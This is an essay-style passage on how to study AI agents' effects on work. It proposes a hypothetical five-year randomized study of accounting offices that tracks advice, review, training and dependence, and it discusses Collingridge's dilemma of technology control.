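People stop noticing infrastructure when it works, so a researcher who asks them what they depend on will get an incomplete answer. Geoffrey Bowker's solution is to study the background first, a method he called infrastructural inversion. Wong describes it as turning attention to the relationships, processes, people and practices that normally stay in the background of an activity.

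Most concerts, for example, last about three hours, partly because theatre owners, ticket staff, unions and car park attendants all plan around that length. Performing an eight-hour piece means changing all these arrangements, which costs so much that orchestras rarely do it. A study of composers alone would miss most of the reasons concerts last as long as they do.

Wong also describes Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company. She and a colleague objected to helping a client that was involved in harming migrant families. Her immediate manager seemed supportive, but a senior executive in effect told her to do her job, and the company hired an outside contractor to help the client instead. A researcher who studied only Francine's decisions would find that she acted on her principles, but would also have to look at who can hire contractors to learn why the client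 still got help.

In an accounting office, inversion would mean spending the first weeks with the people who correct supplier names, chase missing receipts, categorize expenses and write the agent's instructions, rather than at the agent's screen. Star, who studied the worm biologists' software with Ruhleder, recommended including such invisible work in any analysis of infrastructure. She admitted that the subject can be boring, since much of it concerns plugs, standards and forms.

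Researchers who look for hidden dependence will find it, because every activity depends on something. This biases the method, so they also need to compare different workplaces, or the same workplace at different times, to find out whether AI has changed what people depend on.

### A five-year study of accounting offices

Accounting is a good subject for a long-term study because many offices do similar work under the same tax rules, keep careful records and have annual deadlines. The following design is hypothetical, but researchers have used most of its parts separately.

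The researchers recruit 60 offices with about 25 staff each, for a total of about 1,500 people. They draw the offices at random from a national business register, after sorting them by size, local wages and plans to buy agents. They don't ask software suppliers for introductions, because suppliers would recommend their happiest customers. Forty of the offices plan to buy agents, and a lottery decides whether each gets them at the start of year 2 or year 4. The other 20 have no such plans. Some offices will refuse to take part, so the researchers use the register to check whether those offices later lose more staff than the participants do.

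Like the Maryland students who shared instructors, people who share an office provide less information than the same number of strangers would. If a tenth of the variation is between offices, the 1,000 people in the lottery provide about as much information as 290 strangers. That sample should be large enough to detect a large change in whom people consult, but probably not a small change in pay.

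In year 1, the researchers study how the offices work before agents arrive. They record the relations between roles as well as the tasks.

| Relation | What researchers ask staff | How they check the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Whom did you ask about a technical problem in the past two weeks? | Observers count questions |
| Review | Who checked your work, and what did they change? | The accounting software's record of edits |
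| Authority | If two people disagree about a tax return, whose version does the client get? | Records of who approved it |
| Training | Who last taught you something, and how? | Observers note when beginners do difficult work themselves |
| Client contact | Whom do your clients phone first? | Call records, without the content |

*Beyond the tool view of AI* (2026) proposes research on how authority shifts when an algorithm's output starts to carry weight in an organisation. It also proposes studying training, because much of what an organisation knows passes between colleagues by word of mouth. *Being Smart About Smart Tech*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a review by Jarvenpaa and Välikangas of how AI and other digital technologies can weaken this kind of learning.

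The researchers report every answer by rank as well as for the whole office, because an office-wide average could hide opposite changes among partners and trainees. In employees' reviews of their workplaces, senior staff mention AI more often than junior staff do, according to *Positional Technology* (2026).

### Joining the records

Staff answer the survey twice a year. Observers spend two weeks in each of 12 offices every spring and autumn, a total of 48 weeks of fieldwork a year. Some of these offices have no agents. Cappelli (2026), a management scholar at the Wharton School, also studies individual workplaces before and after AI arrives. His colleagues found that three quarters of the public companies where they could trace AI's introduction got little benefit from it, so the observers should expect to spend many weeks in offices where little changes.

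The agents' logs record which model version ran, what kind of task it did and whether a person changed the result. Researchers need to record access and use separately, because otherwise an office that bought agents and ignored them would count as evidence that agents change nothing. At Taobao's support desk, Ni and colleagues found that workers who had the assistant used it in only about a fifth of their chats, and used it less when they were handling several chats at once.

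Researchers can use payroll and tax records to track people after they leave an employer. Without these records, researchers studying only the remaining staff could conclude that AI agents make work more interesting, when the people with the dullest jobs had simply left.

To join these sources, an independent body such as a national statistics office replaces each name with a code and holds the key. It keeps names from researchers and individuals' answers from employers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) is a precedent for linking data on this scale. It linked ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to workers' roles, the tasks in their messages and the finances of public companies, and one of its samples covers more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. It found especially intense use among early-career workers, so it is sensible to watch the relation between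 trainees and seniors. But records from one supplier don't show whether a departing customer has given up AI or moved to a competitor.

Imagine that a trainee named three senior colleagues in the first advice survey and none in year 3. The logs show that an agent matched 300 bank payments to invoices for the trainee that month, and that the trainee changed four of them. Payroll records show the same post at normal pay. These records suggest that the agent has replaced the seniors. But an observer notices that the trainee talks to one of them every morning about difficult clients, which neither of them thinks of as asking for help. The trainee has stopped asking about tax rules but is still learning how to handle people, which the other records don't show.

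### Which results would favour which description

Suppose two offices each start with 24 staff, eight of them trainees. Five years later, each has 18 staff, six of them trainees. Their payrolls look the same.

| | Both offices, year 1 | Office A, year 5 | Office B, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees' technical questions that go to a senior colleague | 70% | 68% | 25% |
| Tax returns that a senior checks line by line | 90% | 88% | 30% |
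| Clients' questions that first reach an accountant they know | 80% | 79% | 35% |
| Staff whose main duty is to supervise agents | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Normal work that gets done on a day without agents | 100% | 85% | 30% |

Substitution describes Office A well. It has fewer people, but they deal with each other and their clients much as before, and they can manage without the agents for a day. Office B has reorganised around its agents and come to depend on them. If most offices looked like A after five years, the infrastructure view would have been wrong about a field where it had a fair chance of being right.

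For the last row, the office has to switch its agents off for a day, with notice and well away from a tax deadline. The researchers should also look for changes among people who never use the agents, such as receptionists and clients, and in exams, insurance policies and job advertisements. Office B's new arrangement would be much harder to reverse if the professional exams no longer tested the skills its trainees had stopped practising.

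A change over time may have causes other than the agents. If the share of trainees' questions that go to senior colleagues falls from 70% to 45% by the end of year 3 in offices that got agents early, but only to 60% in those still waiting, the agents account for 15 points of the fall. The other 10 points may come from chatbots that everyone already has, so 15 points could understate the effect of AI as a whole. After year 4 there is no waiting group, so the researchers can only compare offices that have had agents for longer with offices that started later.

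The researchers should publish their thresholds before year 2, stating, for example, that a fall of less than 10 points in the first row counts as no real change. Otherwise they could describe almost any result as a reorganisation. Even then, the study would cover one profession in one country, and only offices that allow observers. Five years may also be too short, judging by the history of factory electrification.

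### Collingridge's dilemma

The results of even a well-run study may come too late to be useful. David Collingridge described this problem in 1980 in his writing on the social control of technology. While a technology is new enough to control, people don't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it. But, he wrote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

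In year 1, Office B could easily have kept its old way of training people, but it had no evidence of a problem. By year 5 it has the evidence, but the seniors who used to answer questions may have retired. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, thinks this dilemma is particularly serious for "soft" impacts, where people disagree even about which data to collect. There is enough data on these effects only after a great many people have used a technology.

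Early measurement can't remove the first half of the dilemma, because some effects appear only when nearly everyone uses a technology. A study of 60 offices would not produce these effects, and they are also hard to forecast. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* recalls early predictions that the internet and recommendation algorithms would inevitably trap people in echo chambers, and notes that the reality was much more complicated.

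Early measurement helps with the second half, because it can reveal growing dependence while some people still use the old method. If Office B had switched off its agents every year and its output without them had fallen from 85% to 60%, the partners would have had a warning long before it reached 30%, and they could have acted on it without knowing every consequence.

Collingridge's remedies also rely less on foresight than summaries of the dilemma suggest. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted decisions to be easy to correct, and recommended keeping several options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error and managing how entrenched it becomes. He also thought that experience with similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before they knew a new technology in detail. An accounting firm could keep its options open by having trainees prepare one return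 in ten without an AI agent, and by storing its records in a form that a rival supplier's software can read. Experience in surgery already gives it a reason to do the first, since trainees lost much of their practice when hospitals bought robots.

Some of these precautions cost money every year and may turn out to have been unnecessary. A firm that takes them could lose clients to competitors that don't, so professional bodies or regulators may have to require them. Even when a harm is known, it may not be stopped. In the Dutch childcare allowance affair, the courts kept accepting full repayment demands for about two years after the ombudsman's criticism. Genus and Stirling argue that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge but tend to neglect accountability.

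*Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (National Academies, 2017) called for a sustained research programme combining ethnography, surveys, government records and private data. It found surprisingly little data to show which anecdotes about technology and work reflected wider trends, and proposed regular indexes of technical progress and organisational change.

Parts of such a programme now exist. The US Census Bureau ran a supplementary survey on businesses' use of AI from November 2025 to January 2026, one of several current surveys that Castellacci lists. Castellacci also draws on an inventory of 3,611 AI applications in the US federal government and a British register of algorithms in public bodies. If governments keep these lists up to date, researchers can see which applications last. The linked ChatGPT data run to March 2026 and could be extended, although OpenAI controls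 access to the underlying records.

Stanford HAI and Google DeepMind launched the AI for Organizations Grand Challenge in late 2025. Its research primer, *Organizing Intelligence*, includes large simulations of how thousands of interactions add up to collective behaviour. Simulations could help researchers decide what to look for, but they can't show how a particular office worked before it had AI agents if nobody recorded it. Surveys of businesses and lists of applications don't show this either, because they leave out details such as whom a trainee used to ask for help.
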